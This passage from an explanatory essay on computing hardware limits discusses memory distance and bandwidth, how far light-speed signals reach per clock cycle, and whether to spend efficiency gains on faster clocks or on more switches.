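Dettmers illustrates the claim with caches, which are small memories close to the processor. The largest cache uses the same technology as the smallest but is slower because its cells are farther away. This example supports the claim that distance matters, but not that delay grows with the square of distance. On a flat chip, a memory with a thousand times the capacity extends about 32 times as far, so if delay grew with the square of distance, the larger memory would take about a thousand times as long to respond. In a typical desktop processor, the largest cache holds about a thousand times as much as the smallest but takes only about ten times as long to respond.

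Even if the energy needed to move a bit grows only in proportion to distance, the total can be large. Cannell imagines a network the size of a brain, with 10¹⁵ bits in memory chips 3 centimetres from the processor. At his figure of 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, reading every bit once would take about 3,000 joules, and doing so a hundred times per second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids most of this by storing each connection's strength at the connection itself and sending only the neurons' signals, which are about 10,000 times fewer, over long distances. If designers stacked the memory 0.1 millimetres above the logic, each bit would travel a 300th as far and the power would fall to 1 kilowatt.

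Dettmers makes a stronger argument about bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. He argues that a chip that performs 10 quintillion operations per second would be easy to make but useless, because memory could not supply it with data fast enough. Geometry contributes to the problem. Markov notes that the connections to a flat chip depend on its perimeter or surface, while its computing capacity grows with its area or volume. According to Cannell, halving the width of features fits four times as many transistors on the chip but at best doubles the number of connections to the outside.

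Between Nvidia's two latest generations of chips, the GB200 and Rubin, low-precision arithmetic sped up more than memory did, so a chip must now do about 1.5 times as many operations on each byte it reads from memory to stay busy. Even at 22.2 terabytes per second, the highest bandwidth reported for Rubin, the chip can do nearly 1,600 4-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Software can keep the chip busy by reusing each number many times, which is easier in training than when a model answers a single user.

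### How far a signal gets in one clock step

Because nothing travels faster than light, a faster clock reduces how far a signal can travel in one clock cycle. The maximum distance is the speed of light divided by the clock rate. The last column of the table gives the number of transistors within that distance on a flat surface, using TechInsights' estimate of N2's transistor density.

| Clock rate | Distance light travels per step | Transistors within reach |
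|---|---|---|
| 5 GHz | 6 centimetres | 3.5 trillion |
| 1 THz | 0.3 millimetres | 88 million |
| 1 PHz | 300 nanometres | 88 |

At 5 GHz, light can reach more transistors in one cycle than any ordinary chip contains. At 1 terahertz, it can cross only a small corner of the chip, and at 1 petahertz it reaches fewer transistors than a 4-bit multiplier needs. If the signal has to return within the same cycle, it can travel only half as far and reach a quarter as many transistors.

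Designers already let distant parts of a chip work several steps apart, so a signal does not need to cross the whole chip in one step. A terahertz chip could consist of many small blocks that rarely wait for one another. Requests to memory would still take many steps, however, because a request to memory 3 centimetres away takes at least 200 picoseconds to go there and back. That is less than one step at 2 GHz, but 200 steps at 1 THz and 200,000 at 1 PHz.

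Smaller transistors make high clock speeds more useful, because a signal can reach more of them in one clock cycle. With transistors 5 nm wide, about 130 times as many would be within reach at any clock rate, so a petahertz clock could coordinate roughly 11,000 of them. But a very fast computer has to be very compact, which concentrates its heat. The petahertz devices described earlier would therefore need extremely low energy per operation, as well as high speed, to form a useful computer.

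### Spending a hundredfold gain in efficiency

Suppose a 10-square-centimetre chip runs at 2 GHz and uses 1 kilowatt, or 100 watts per square centimetre. If engineers cut the energy per operation to a hundredth and keep the power and cooling the same, the chip can do a hundred times as many operations per second, however the designers achieve the increase.

Designers could keep the same number of switches and run them at 200 GHz, or keep the clock at 2 GHz and install a hundred times as many switches. They could also install ten times as many switches and run them ten times faster. The choice matters for tasks whose steps must run in order, because only a faster clock can shorten them.

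| | All on speed | Divided equally | All on more switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 200 GHz | 20 GHz | 2 GHz |
| Number of switches | unchanged | 10 times | 100 times |
| Distance light travels per step | 1.5 millimetres | 1.5 centimetres | 15 centimetres |
| Speedup if 1% of the task must run in order | 100 times | 92 times | 50 times |
| Speedup if 10% must run in order | 100 times | 53 times | 9 times |

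The speedups assume that memory can keep up with the clock, which is least likely at the highest clock speed. At 200 GHz, light would take 40 clock cycles to reach memory 3 centimetres away and return. Silicon circuits are also unlikely to run at 200 GHz, since the 2003 roadmap projected only about 30 GHz for them. At 30 GHz, the faster clock would account for a factor of 15 of the gain, and designers could use the rest to install nearly seven times as many switches.

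If the whole gain were used to add switches, each switch would have to take up a hundredth of today's area, which is close to the assumed limit for 5 nm transistors, or the switches would have to fill a hundred layers that each give off a hundredth of the heat. A data centre could then run a hundred copies of an AI model at the present speed. Using the gain for speed instead would let one copy run up to a hundred times faster, which matters more for research in which each result depends on the one before.

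Designers may not be free to choose between faster switches and more of them, because many ways of saving energy also slow the switches. Markov cites work in which circuits at very low voltage use up to 100 times less energy but run more slowly, so the energy saved can be used only to run more switches. Adiabatic circuits have the same drawback. To run a hundred times as many switches on the same power, a chip must run each one at a tenth of the speed. It then does ten times as many operations per second, but any calculation whose steps must run in order takes ten times as long.
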